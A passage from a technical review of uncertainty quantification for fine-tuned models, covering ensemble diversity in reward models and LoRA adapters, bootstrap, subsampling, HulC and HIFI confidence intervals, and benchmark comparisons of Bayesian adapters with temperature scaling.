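Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained a language model five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out data. The researchers then used one reward model to pick the best of several candidate texts and scored that text with the others. Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the text too, while those from other runs scored it significantly lower. Larger models showed the same gap. The members of an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed would therefore have agreed on many of these mistakes.

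Pretraining the reward models separately didn't remove all their shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to write summaries that the ensemble scored highly, the summaries became too long, because all the reward models overrated long summaries. The reward models had different pretraining seeds but were trained on the same human preferences.

Starting from a shared pretrained model seems to hurt ensembles of image classifiers less. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles of five networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model with ensembles from five separate pretraining runs. The ensembles from separate runs were more accurate by 0.17 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.42 points on SUN-397, a set of scenes in 397 categories. The paper also measured accuracy along a straight line between the weights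 of two networks fine-tuned from the same model. Accuracy never dropped much, so the two networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of good solutions. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) likewise found that, with little target data, varying the pretrained model gives better ensembles than varying the fine-tuning.

A single basin can still contain quite different models. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) found ensembles within one basin that nearly matched ordinary ensembles, but only by training the members to imitate networks from other basins.

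LoRA adds randomness because each adapter starts with its own random matrix A. To test whether this makes adapters behave differently, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, trained 15 adapters with different seeds to predict brain activity in people watching films. The weight corrections of any two adapters were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.026, but the resulting changes in the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.934.

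The adapters' weights look unrelated because each row of the correction BA is a combination of the rows of A, and A barely moves from its random starting point. Two adapters can therefore compute nearly the same function with very different weights. The part of each adapter's predictions that was specific to that adapter had essentially no correlation with the measured brain activity (−0.003). Adding members that differed only in their seed stopped helping after about 12 members, but adding one with a different pretrained model or output layer still improved the ensemble.

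This weakens part of the argument in *LoRA-Ensemble*. Mühlematter and colleagues maintain that LoRA members are more diverse than fully fine-tuned ones, partly on the grounds that their weights are nearly perpendicular. Their better evidence is that the LoRA members disagreed more often when diagnosing skin lesions. On that task, averaging raised accuracy by 4.8 points over a single LoRA model, compared with 1.7 points for full fine-tuning. But on iNaturalist the gain was only 1.6 points with LoRA and 7.0 with full fine-tuning, and on CIFAR-100 the gains were about equal. LoRA members are evidently not always more diverse, and a user should check them on held-out data. If averaging hardly improves accuracy or NLL, the members probably make many of the same mistakes, and their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right.

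### Making members differ

Varying either the order of the training examples or the starting values of LoRA's matrix A is enough to get some benefit from averaging. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the order mattered more. Stopping after one to three passes through the training data, or penalising predictions that differ from the pretrained model's, could eliminate the benefit. These measures reduce overconfidence, but they also keep all ensemble members close to the same starting point.

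Giving each member its own random weighting of the examples can also help. In *POETS* (2026), which uses ensembles to guide the training of language models, this reweighting was essential for diversity, and raising the adapter rank from 16 to 256 increased diversity further. But Ying and colleagues found that the correlation between two members' errors hardly changed when they removed whole films so that the members shared 44% of their training material instead of 99%. Those errors include the noise in the brain recordings, which is the same for every member, so the correlation may have hidden real differences between the models.

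Sadrtdinov and colleagues first fine-tuned one network, then trained the other members from that network with a temporarily higher learning rate. On SUN-397, this raised the accuracy of a five-member ensemble from 62.2% to 64.2%, close to the 64.7% reached by an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. When the learning rate was too high, the networks left the low-loss region containing the first network and lost the benefit of pretraining, and the ensemble got worse.

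Other methods try to make ensembles cheaper:

- Farag, Hoxha and colleagues (2026), in *ST-LoRA*, save several adapters from one training run in which the learning rate repeatedly falls and rises. On images of cauliflower and sweet pepper, the result was competitive with saving whole networks.
- Anumasa and Liu (2026), in *EulerLoRA*, make random variations of two shared adapters. They report results comparable to or better than those of 16 separate adapters, with about 69% fewer trainable weights.
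- BatchEnsemble shares almost everything and gives each member only its own scaling factors. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that in a small network for recognising digits, four such members almost never disagreed, even on unfamiliar inputs.

### Why the spread is not a confidence interval

An ensemble's spread shows how much the prediction depends on the random seed, but a confidence interval has to account for how much the model would change if it were trained on a different sample of patients.

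In the earlier example, 33 of 110 patients with identical records relapsed, so the natural estimate of their risk is 33/110 = 0.30. Computing it with five random seeds gives 0.30 each time, so the spread across seeds is zero. But another 110 patients might easily have included 28 or 38 relapses, and the standard error of the estimate is 0.044. The spread across seeds is also zero for a linear probe trained to convergence with a penalty on large weights. Its loss has a single minimum, so every seed leads to the same head, however few photographs it was trained on.

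With a full network, the seed does affect the result, and the spread across seeds can be smaller or larger than the variation between samples. No general rule converts one into the other.

The spread also doesn't measure bias. If the systematic error equals one standard error, an otherwise correct 95% interval contains the true value only 83% of the time. At two standard errors, this falls to 48%. For example, the reward models that all overrated long summaries agreed closely because they shared an error.

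### Bootstrap, subsampling and HulC

Nobody can collect hundreds of new target datasets, so resampling methods simulate them from the data at hand. The bootstrap draws n examples with replacement from a dataset of n, refits the model, and repeats this B times. The middle 95% of the B estimates forms the 95% confidence interval. For the 110 patients, this interval is nearly the same as the standard one, 0.22 to 0.39. The random reweighting that Lee and colleagues used to sample from a posterior works similarly.

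Neural networks complicate the bootstrap. A bootstrap sample contains on average only 63% of the distinct examples, or about 208 of the 329 retinal photographs, so each refitted network has less information than the original. Each refit also has its own random seed. If the final estimate averages hundreds of fits, the seeds have almost no effect on it, but they still add to the spread of the individual fits, so an interval computed from that spread is too wide.

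Subsampling draws r of the n examples without replacement. The ensemble subsampling method of Meng and Li averages the B fits and estimates the variance of that average from the influence of each example. Let W_bi be 1 if fit b used example i and 0 otherwise, and let f_b(x) be that fit's prediction. Bars denote averages over the B fits. The influence of example i is the covariance

cᵢ = (1/B) Σ_b (W_bi − W̄ᵢ)(f_b(x) − f̄(x))

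and the variance estimate is

s²(x) = [n(n − 1) / (n − r)²] Σᵢ cᵢ²

A patient has a large influence if the fits that include them predict noticeably higher risks than the fits that leave them out. An estimate that depends heavily on a few such patients would probably have been different in another sample. When each "fit" is the average outcome of its subsample and B is very large, the formula gives exactly the textbook variance of a mean, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.044 for the 110 patients.

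With a limited number of fits, each cᵢ also contains random noise, and squaring prevents the noise from cancelling. For a plain average, the formula overstates the variance by a factor of about 1 + n/B. With n = 1,000 examples and B = 500 fits, this makes the interval about 1.7 times as long as it should be.

HulC, a method by Kuchibhotla, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, needs far fewer fits and no variance formula. It splits the data into separate parts, fits a model to each, and reports the range from the lowest estimate to the highest. If each estimate is equally likely to be above or below the truth, six estimates all fall on the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03, so the range contains the truth 97% of the time.

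This guarantee fails if the estimates are biased. If each estimate has an 80% chance of being too high, coverage drops to 74%. Bias is likely because each model gets only a sixth of the data, which for the retinal dataset would be about 55 photographs, including two or three of mild disease.

### HIFI: one large adaptation and many small ones

The bootstrap and subsampling both require hundreds of fits, which is expensive with a large pretrained model. HIFI, by Chen and colleagues, does most of the learning once and repeats only a small correction. It splits the labelled data into two independent samples and works as follows:

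1. Adapt the pretrained model to the first, larger sample with LoRA. Merge the adapter into the weights and freeze them. The result is a first estimate of the mean outcome for any input.
2. Draw B subsamples or bootstrap samples from the second sample.
3. For each one, train a small new adapter and head to predict what must be added to the first estimate. The head's last layer starts at zero, so training starts from no correction.
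4. Average the B corrections and add them to the first estimate. Calculate the interval from the variance formula, with the corrections as f_b(x) and n as the size of the second sample. With the bootstrap, use the middle 95% of the corrections instead.

For yes/no outcomes, we add the correction to the first estimate on the logit scale. Suppose the patient's true risk is 0.3, a logit of −0.85, and the first estimate is 0.45, a logit of −0.20. The right correction is −0.65. If the small adapters' corrections average −0.60 with a standard error of 0.20, the corrected logit is −0.80, with a 95% interval from −1.19 to −0.41. As a probability, the estimate is 0.31, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.40.

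HIFI never repeats the first step, so its interval doesn't include the variation in the first estimate between samples. This is valid if the second step works. Because the second sample is independent of the first, the second step can treat the first estimate as fixed and learn to correct its error. Any error that the small adapters can't learn from the second sample remains as bias.

Chen and colleagues also give a simplified cost calculation. Suppose the cost of a fit is proportional to the number of trainable weights times the number of examples. Direct resampling trains p weights on 4r examples B times, at a cost of 4Bpr. HIFI trains 0.8p weights once on 16r examples and 0.2p weights B times on r examples, at a cost of 12.8pr + 0.2Bpr. The ratio is

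HIFI / direct = 3.2/B + 0.05

With B = 500, this is 5.6%. For large B, the cost of the first step hardly matters and the ratio approaches 5%.

Real savings were somewhat smaller, because training even a small adapter requires running its examples through the large frozen network. HIFI used between 8% and 20% of the computation of direct resampling. With an 8-billion-weight text model and 500 subsamples, it took 1 hour 21 minutes on one GPU instead of 7 hours 37 minutes. Part of the speedup comes from training many adapters at the same time on the shared network.

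### Testing the intervals

Checking a confidence interval requires knowing the true mean, so Chen and colleagues invented two tasks in which it is known. In one, each image shows a circle, square or triangle, and the outcome is the shape's area times 1, 2 or 3, depending on the shape, plus random noise. In the other, a sentence in English or Chinese mentions how long before a flight a passenger arrives, and the outcome is whether the passenger catches it. The true probability depends only on the time, and is 0.34 for a passenger who arrives 49 minutes before departure.

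They repeated each experiment 100 times with new data and recorded how often the 95% intervals contained the true value for 500 fixed images or 424 fixed texts. They tested three image networks with about 87 million weights each and three text models with roughly 8 to 11 billion. Every method had 9,700 labelled examples, of which HIFI used 8,500 for the first step and 1,200 for the second, including validation data. The table gives the lowest and highest average coverage across the three models.

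| Method | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| HIFI with subsampling | 0.937–0.955 | 0.926–0.945 |
| HIFI with the bootstrap | 0.938–0.953 | 0.930–0.970 |
| HulC | 0.906–0.965 | 0.885–0.932 |
| Bayesian credible intervals | 0.764–0.993 | 0.598–0.998 |

HIFI stayed between 0.926 and 0.970 with all six models. HulC fell short with all three text models, as one would expect if networks trained on about 1,500 examples each were biased.

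The Bayesian results don't carry over to the methods in the previous section, because Chen and colleagues didn't test Laplace-LoRA or BLoB. They instead adapted a 2021 method by Sun and colleagues that samples the adapter's weights with a noisy form of gradient training. In most settings it began collecting samples after 600 steps of eight examples, about half a pass through the data, which may be too early to represent the posterior.

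The text models also had different priors. Coverage was nearly complete for the model whose weights had a prior variance of 1, and lowest for the model with a variance of 0.01. Other settings differed too, but a narrow prior is known to produce intervals that are too short. The experiment shows that the coverage of credible intervals can be far from nominal, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens with better-tuned intervals.

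HIFI's intervals were valid but long, averaging 0.31 to 0.52 on the probability scale for the flight task. With 9,700 labelled examples, the interval for a passenger with a probability of 0.34 could run from about 0.2 to 0.5 or wider. Counting outcomes for 110 passengers with exactly the same arrival time as this one would give an interval about 0.18 long, but real inputs rarely repeat.

### What the coverage depends on

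Coverage near 95% required plenty of data for the first step. In a separate experiment with one text model, Chen and colleagues kept the second sample fixed and reduced the first from 8,500 examples to 4,500 and then 2,000. The intervals became longer, but coverage fell further below 95%. The first estimate probably had larger errors, which the small adapters could only partly correct.

Direct resampling of all 9,700 examples was far too conservative, with coverage near 100% for nominal 95% intervals, while HIFI's coverage was between 92.8% and 95.5%. With subsampling, HIFI's intervals were also much shorter.

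Some of this advantage may come from the setup. The direct method used only the small adapters of HIFI's second step, so it had less capacity to learn the task. It also made only 500 fits to subsamples of 9,000 examples. For a plain average, the variance formula would overestimate the variance by a factor of about 19 with that many fits, making intervals more than four times too long. For HIFI, the variance factor is 3. If the experiments used the formula without a correction, it may also have widened HIFI's subsampling intervals and hidden some bias. On the image task, these intervals were 10% to 31% longer than the bootstrap ones, although the estimates at their centres were more accurate. The formula can't be the whole explanation, because the bootstrap doesn't use it and the direct method's bootstrap intervals were also conservative.

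The theory behind HIFI is asymptotic, so coverage approaches 95% as the samples grow but isn't guaranteed at any particular size. It assumes that bias is negligible and that the first step leaves a correction the small adapters can learn. Chen and colleagues motivate the second assumption with an idealised type of network rather than the transformers they tested. Coverage may also fail for a set of exceptional inputs, which could include an unusual patient, though this set shrinks as the samples grow.

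The invented tasks probably suit these assumptions, since the outcome depends on a shape and its area, or on a single time, whereas medical outcomes may depend on many subtle features at once. Chen and colleagues also applied HIFI to real breast cancer tissue, where it predicted the activity of 313 genes from microscope images about as accurately as an existing method and added an interval to each prediction. They couldn't check the intervals' coverage, because nobody knows the true mean activity at each location.

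Splitting a small target dataset leaves few examples for each step. Dividing the 329 retinal photographs in the same proportions would leave about 41 for the second step, perhaps two of them showing mild disease. If the estimate for mild disease rests on two photographs, no number of refits can show how much it would change with other patients. With so little data, conformal prediction can still give valid prediction sets for the grade, but not an interval for a patient's risk.

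## How the methods compare on the same tasks

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced a method and compared it with older ones, and these papers differ in their models, training lengths and baselines. Bayesian Adaptation Gym, by Samplawski and colleagues, compares nine methods on the same tasks in one framework.

The models tested were Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion that also accept images. Each had rank-8 adapters on two matrices in every attention layer and on the output layer. The nine methods were ordinary LoRA, LoRA with weight decay, temperature scaling, test-time dropout, an ensemble of ten adapters, Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, ScalaBL and the training-free method. The sampling methods averaged ten predictions, and each result was a mean over four random seeds.

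Samplawski and colleagues kept the settings from each method's original code instead of tuning them for the new models. Four of the five researchers helped invent ScalaBL, so the benchmark isn't entirely neutral.

### Temperature scaling as the baseline

Earlier papers mostly tested Bayesian adapters on multiple-choice questions such as OpenBookQA, where fine-tuning barely improves recent models. All methods then have nearly the same accuracy and differ mainly in how much they lower confidence, which temperature scaling can also do with a single parameter. Samplawski and colleagues argue that such tests can't distinguish Bayesian adaptation from simple recalibration. Their OpenBookQA results, given here as ECE, then NLL, support this.

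| Method | 0.6 billion weights | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 20.9% / 1.213 | 5.6% / 0.350 | 4.6% / 0.281 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.6% / 0.782 | 3.3% / 0.221 | 3.1% / 0.158 |
| BLoB | 5.2% / 0.741 | 3.3% / 0.217 | 2.5% / 0.159 |
| ScalaBL | 4.6% / 0.785 | 2.6% / 0.210 | 1.8% / 0.134 |
| Training-free method | 11.0% / 0.909 | 4.1% / 0.268 | 2.7% / 0.188 |
| Ensemble | 17.5% / 1.063 | 5.7% / 0.285 | 2.3% / 0.131 |
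| Laplace-LoRA | 12.2% / 0.925 | 7.1% / 0.245 | 15.2% / 0.276 |

Laplace-LoRA did much worse on ARC-Challenge. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it answered 87.9% of the questions correctly but had an ECE of 42.9%, so its average confidence was only about 45%. Its posterior was evidently far too wide, as in the failed ARC-Easy run by BLoB's inventors.

The Bayesian methods have no advantage on the datasets with more room for improvement either. Fine-tuning raises accuracy by at least 29 points on Circuit Logic and SymbolicRegressionQA, but ordinary LoRA is already well calibrated there. On SymbolicRegressionQA, the 8-billion-weight model had an NLL of 0.092 with ordinary LoRA, 0.090 with temperature scaling, 0.102 with BLoB and 0.141 with ScalaBL. Both datasets are also large, with 10,000 training examples.

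Bayesian training had a clearer benefit on MathVerse, which has 1,465 training examples and where ordinary fine-tuning hardly improves accuracy. BLoB reached 56.9% accuracy and ScalaBL 58.4%, compared with 51.3% for ordinary LoRA. Temperature scaling can't raise accuracy because it never changes the model's answer. The test set has only 315 questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The benchmark's ensembles may be weaker than they should be. The NLL of an averaged forecast can never exceed the average NLL of its members. On SymbolicRegressionQA the ensemble's NLL was 0.132, so its members must have averaged at least that, which is worse than the single adapter's 0.092. The members were probably trained differently from the single adapter.

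### The effect of more training data

WinoGrande's nested training sets show how the comparison changes with the amount of data. The table gives the NLL of the 8-billion-parameter model. Assigning 50% to each option would give an NLL of 0.69.

| Method | 160 examples | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 3.030 | 2.614 | 1.415 | 0.362 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.636 | 0.583 | 0.516 | 0.369 |
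| Laplace-LoRA | 0.652 | 0.605 | 0.466 | 0.338 |
| BLoB | 0.722 | 0.613 | 0.439 | 0.356 |
| ScalaBL | 0.803 | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.390 |
| Training-free method | 2.060 | 1.867 | 0.993 | 0.361 |
| Ensemble | 2.540 | 1.803 | 0.738 | 0.358 |

Bayesian methods have a large advantage over ordinary LoRA on the small training sets, but it almost vanishes by 10,234 examples. Part of the advantage arises because ordinary LoRA trained for too long. It went through the smallest set 125 times, and the benchmark has no point estimate with early stopping for comparison.

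Whether BLoB beats temperature scaling depends on the metric. With 160 examples, temperature scaling had the best NLL, but BLoB had the best Brier score (0.390 against 0.413) and was slightly more accurate (73.9% against 71.7%). BLoB's poor NLL probably comes from a few very confident mistakes, which the Brier score penalises less.

Temperature scaling also used more labels, because Samplawski and colleagues fitted the temperature on 30,164 held-out examples, almost 190 times the smallest training set. Anyone with that many labels would use most of them for training. But the temperature is a single parameter, so fitting it takes little data. If the scaled probabilities match the data reasonably well, estimating the temperature from n examples adds only about 1/(2n) to the average NLL, or 0.01 with 50 examples.

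The held-out questions also seem to differ from the test questions. With 10,234 training examples, temperature scaling made the test NLL worse at all five model sizes, which would be unlikely if the 30,164 held-out examples came from the same population as the test questions. The WinoGrande results may therefore understate how much temperature scaling could help if the temperature were fitted on more representative questions.

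Another risk with very small models is that they can have a low calibration error without learning anything useful. With 0.6 billion weights and 640 examples, BLoB had an ECE of 1.6%, against 40.1% for ordinary LoRA, but it was right only 50.1% of the time on questions with two options. Its ECE was low because its confidence was also near 0.5. Lin and colleagues saw a similar failure on the same task with Llama 2, using an older method that gives every LoRA weight its own Gaussian.

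### Noisy images and unfamiliar questions

Samplawski and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter image model on SLAKE's medical scans with increasing amounts of added noise. Accuracy fell sharply for every method. At the highest noise level, ordinary LoRA, with or without weight decay, remained confident in its wrong answers. BLoB, ScalaBL, Laplace-LoRA and the training-free method produced predictions with much higher entropy when they were wrong, and temperature scaling was competitive with them.

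High entropy on errors doesn't prove that a method detected the noise, because a model that always reported 50% would have the highest possible entropy on every error. A temperature fitted on clean scans responds to noise only through the logits, so its good result suggests that generally lower confidence explains much of the difference.

Two tests with text separate these effects better. In the first, the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on OpenBookQA and then tested on questions about university subjects. In the second, the 4-billion-parameter model was trained to evaluate logical formulas and then tested on the same kind of problem drawn as a circuit. The table gives NLL.

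| Method | Computer science | Mathematics | Physics | Circuit diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 1.230 | 1.638 | 1.692 | 0.773 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.764 | 1.028 | 0.965 | 0.848 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.844 | 1.042 | 0.992 | 0.703 |
| BLoB | 0.949 | 1.115 | 1.215 | 0.676 |
| ScalaBL | 0.861 | 1.053 | 1.039 | 0.674 |
| Training-free method | 0.984 | 1.321 | 1.291 | 0.650 |

Temperature scaling did best on all three subjects. The adapter was already overconfident on OpenBookQA, so the temperature fitted there lowered confidence on the new subjects too. The adapter was well calibrated on the formulas, with an ECE of 2.5%, so the temperature fitted there did not help when the format changed, and it raised the ECE on the diagrams from 26.6% to 29.3%.

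The Bayesian methods did better on the diagrams, but they didn't solve them. Nearly all methods had an accuracy of about 61.3%, which suggests that the models gave almost every diagram the same answer. A model that gave that answer with 61.3% confidence each time would have an NLL of 0.67, and only the training-free method had a lower one. However, its lower confidence raised the NLL on ordinary formulas from 0.288 to 0.413. The method's search is supposed to limit the rise on the training data to 0.3%, so it may not have worked as intended.

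### Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, the model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. Samplawski and colleagues started with ten labelled plots from SymbolicRegressionQA. In each round, they trained a new adapter for 1,000 steps, scored 1,000 random unlabelled plots and added labels for the ten with the highest scores. Point estimates used the entropy of the forecast as the score, which is also high for noisy questions. The Bayesian methods used only the epistemic part of the entropy.

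All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL than the point estimates. ScalaBL did especially well, followed by the ensemble and the training-free method, while BLoB was only about as good as test-time dropout. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that Laplace-LoRA estimates the curvature poorly with so few examples, and suggest that ScalaBL benefits from having so few random quantities to learn.

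They consider this the strongest case for Bayesian adapters, but NLL could be lower because the methods chose more useful examples or because they may be better calibrated after training on a few dozen examples. Running each method on randomly chosen examples as well would separate these explanations.

### Time and memory

Temperature scaling takes one pass through the network per prediction, like ordinary LoRA. BLoB, ScalaBL, the training-free method, dropout and the ensemble take ten. A new draw of the random weights changes the adapters in the early layers, which changes the input to every later layer, so little of the computation from the previous draw can be reused. If only the output layer had random weights, the earlier layers would need to run only once.

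The sampling methods need no more memory than ordinary LoRA, because the draws run one after another. Laplace-LoRA was slower than ordinary LoRA, even though it doesn't run the network once per draw. It also used far more memory than any other method, and the gap grew with model size. Training typically took only 5 to 20 minutes on one GPU for all methods.

Samplawski and colleagues conclude that, for someone who mainly wants calibrated probabilities, collecting held-out data and fitting a temperature is probably simpler than Bayesian adaptation.

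### Why the methods' own papers report larger gains

The choice of baseline explains much of the difference. On the small WinoGrande set, BLoB reduced ECE from 29.8% to 9.4% with Llama 2 in its original paper, and from 22.7% to 10.8% with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 in the benchmark. Both are large gains over ordinary LoRA. The benchmark gain looks small only when BLoB is compared with temperature scaling, which reached 12.6%.

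Newer models also have less overconfidence to correct. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 answers 92.4% of OpenBookQA questions correctly, so overconfidence can add at most 7.6 points to its ECE.

The settings probably matter more for Laplace-LoRA. The original paper reports that the method reduced ECE on the small WinoGrande set from 31.2% to 2.1%, but the benchmark's version still had an ECE of 18.9%. That model had 76% accuracy and an NLL of 0.605, which is too low for an average confidence of 95% but consistent with one of about 57%, so the correction had turned overconfidence into underconfidence. Tuning the prior for Qwen3 might give a much better result, but it requires held-out labels, which the method is meant to do without.

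Another group, Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), repeated part of the benchmark in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, running the nine methods on OpenBookQA and SLAKE with 4-billion-weight models. On OpenBookQA, the NLL was 0.293 for temperature scaling, 0.299 for BLoB and 0.285 for ScalaBL, almost exactly the original values. On SLAKE, BLoB was ahead with 0.242, against 0.278 for temperature scaling. Because they used the benchmark's own code, their run shows that the results are repeatable but wouldn't reveal a flaw in that code.

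They also added their own method, which draws weights from the posterior by adding noise after each training step. To limit the effect of rare, very large gradient errors, it takes the median of three gradient estimates and restricts how far a fourth can move the result. It had the best NLL on OpenBookQA (0.264) but not on SLAKE (0.254). The paper's convergence proofs cover a different step-size rule from the one used in these experiments.

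### Images and depth

The methods rank less consistently on images. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026) fine-tuned SAM2, a large pretrained segmentation network, to label every pixel of a photograph. They trained one model on 2,975 street scenes and another on 795 indoor scenes, and also tested the street model on scenes with artificial rain and fog.

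The sub-ensemble shares one encoder among ten separately initialised decoders. Test-time augmentation flips and rescales each image and averages the predictions. The table gives each method's ECE and its time per street scene.

| Method | Street | Indoor | Rain | Fog | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.95% | 16.80% | 5.09% | 3.09% | 59 ms |
| Sub-ensemble | 0.65% | 11.21% | 7.07% | 4.82% | 315 ms |
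| Test-time dropout | 1.30% | 13.15% | 5.33% | 5.67% | 656 ms |
| Test-time augmentation | 1.76% | 3.01% | 0.84% | 7.46% | 203 ms |
| Evidential loss | 4.97% | 7.13% | 12.24% | 14.26% | 73 ms |

No method was best everywhere. Test-time augmentation had by far the lowest ECE in rain, but in fog its ECE was more than twice the ordinary model's, so a good result under one shift is weak evidence of a good result under another. Landgraf and colleagues don't report variation between runs and didn't test temperature scaling, which might have removed much of the calibration error on the indoor scenes.

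The sub-ensemble was better at locating mistakes. On street scenes, 91.7% of the wrongly labelled pixels had above-median uncertainty, compared with 76.2% for ordinary fine-tuning and 51.1% for the evidential loss. Random uncertainties would give 50%. But the sub-ensemble segmented less accurately, with an average overlap of 74.4% against 76.6%.

An earlier study from the same group, *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models in Monocular Depth* (2025), compared five methods for a numerical outcome, the distance to each point in a photograph. The best at telling accurate from inaccurate estimates was also one of the cheapest. It adds a second output to the network, so that it predicts a variance s² along with the distance μ, and trains both with the loss

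½ [(y − μ)² / s² + ln s²]

where y is the true distance. This method matched the ordinary network's speed, while dropout took about ten times as long and the sub-ensemble nearly three times. On street scenes, though, its distance estimates were noticeably worse than the ordinary network's.

The loss is lowest when s² equals the average squared error. A network that fits its training distances too closely therefore also learns too small a variance, much as a classifier becomes overconfident. The study measured how well the variances rank the pixels, but it did not check whether intervals based on them contain the true distance as often as they should.

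For other regression tasks, most of the evidence comes from the papers that introduced the methods. Bergna and colleagues report that GAPA had a better NLL than dropout, an ensemble and last-layer Laplace on three large datasets.

Ensembles have a better reputation outside the adapter benchmark. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, lists strong calibration among their advantages and says that variational methods, the family BLoB belongs to, do worse than ensembles when the data shift. In *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), averaging three image transformers raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.7% to 82.2%, and temperature scaling improved the ensemble's calibration further. Those transformers were pretrained separately, whereas the benchmark's adapters share one pretrained model. That sharing is a likely reason BLoB and ScalaBL often beat the ensemble on the benchmark.

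### Guarantees, data and costs by family

The benchmark and the two image studies don't measure the coverage of prediction sets or intervals, so the guarantees in the table come from the theory behind each method.

| Family | What it guarantees | Data it needs | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing and other training losses | Nothing about new cases | Training data, plus some held-out data to choose settings | About one training run; one pass per prediction | Can make easy cases underconfident; accuracy drops after a shift |
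| Temperature scaling | No coverage; never changes the answer | Labelled held-out examples | Almost nothing | Cases with equal logits but different accuracy; shifts that the logits don't reflect |
| Conformal prediction | Sets contain the outcome at the stated rate, on average, if cases are exchangeable | Held-out labels that played no part in training | Almost nothing for the split version | Large sets from weak models; uneven coverage across groups; shift |
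| Priors from pretraining | Credible intervals that are right if the prior and model are | Target data; some versions need pretraining data or unlabelled inputs | One run for a point estimate; several passes per prediction when sampling | A prior that is too narrow, or unsuitable context inputs |
| Laplace-LoRA | The same, if the Gaussian and linear approximations also hold | Training data; held-out labels help to set the width | No retraining, but a lot of memory | Can become badly underconfident |
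| BLoB and ScalaBL | The same, if the approximate posterior is accurate | Training data | One training run; about ten passes per prediction | Small models may learn nothing; little gain with plenty of data |
| Training-free noise | Nothing about coverage | A finished adapter and some training examples | A short search; about ten passes per prediction | Changes too little when the adapter has overfitted |
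| Ensembles and dropout | Nothing about coverage | Training data | One pass per member or draw; ensembles also train every member | Shared errors look like certainty |
| HIFI | Confidence intervals for the average outcome, valid as samples grow if bias is negligible | Two independent labelled samples; 9,700 examples in its tests | One large adaptation and hundreds of small ones | Small datasets, and errors the small adapters can't correct |
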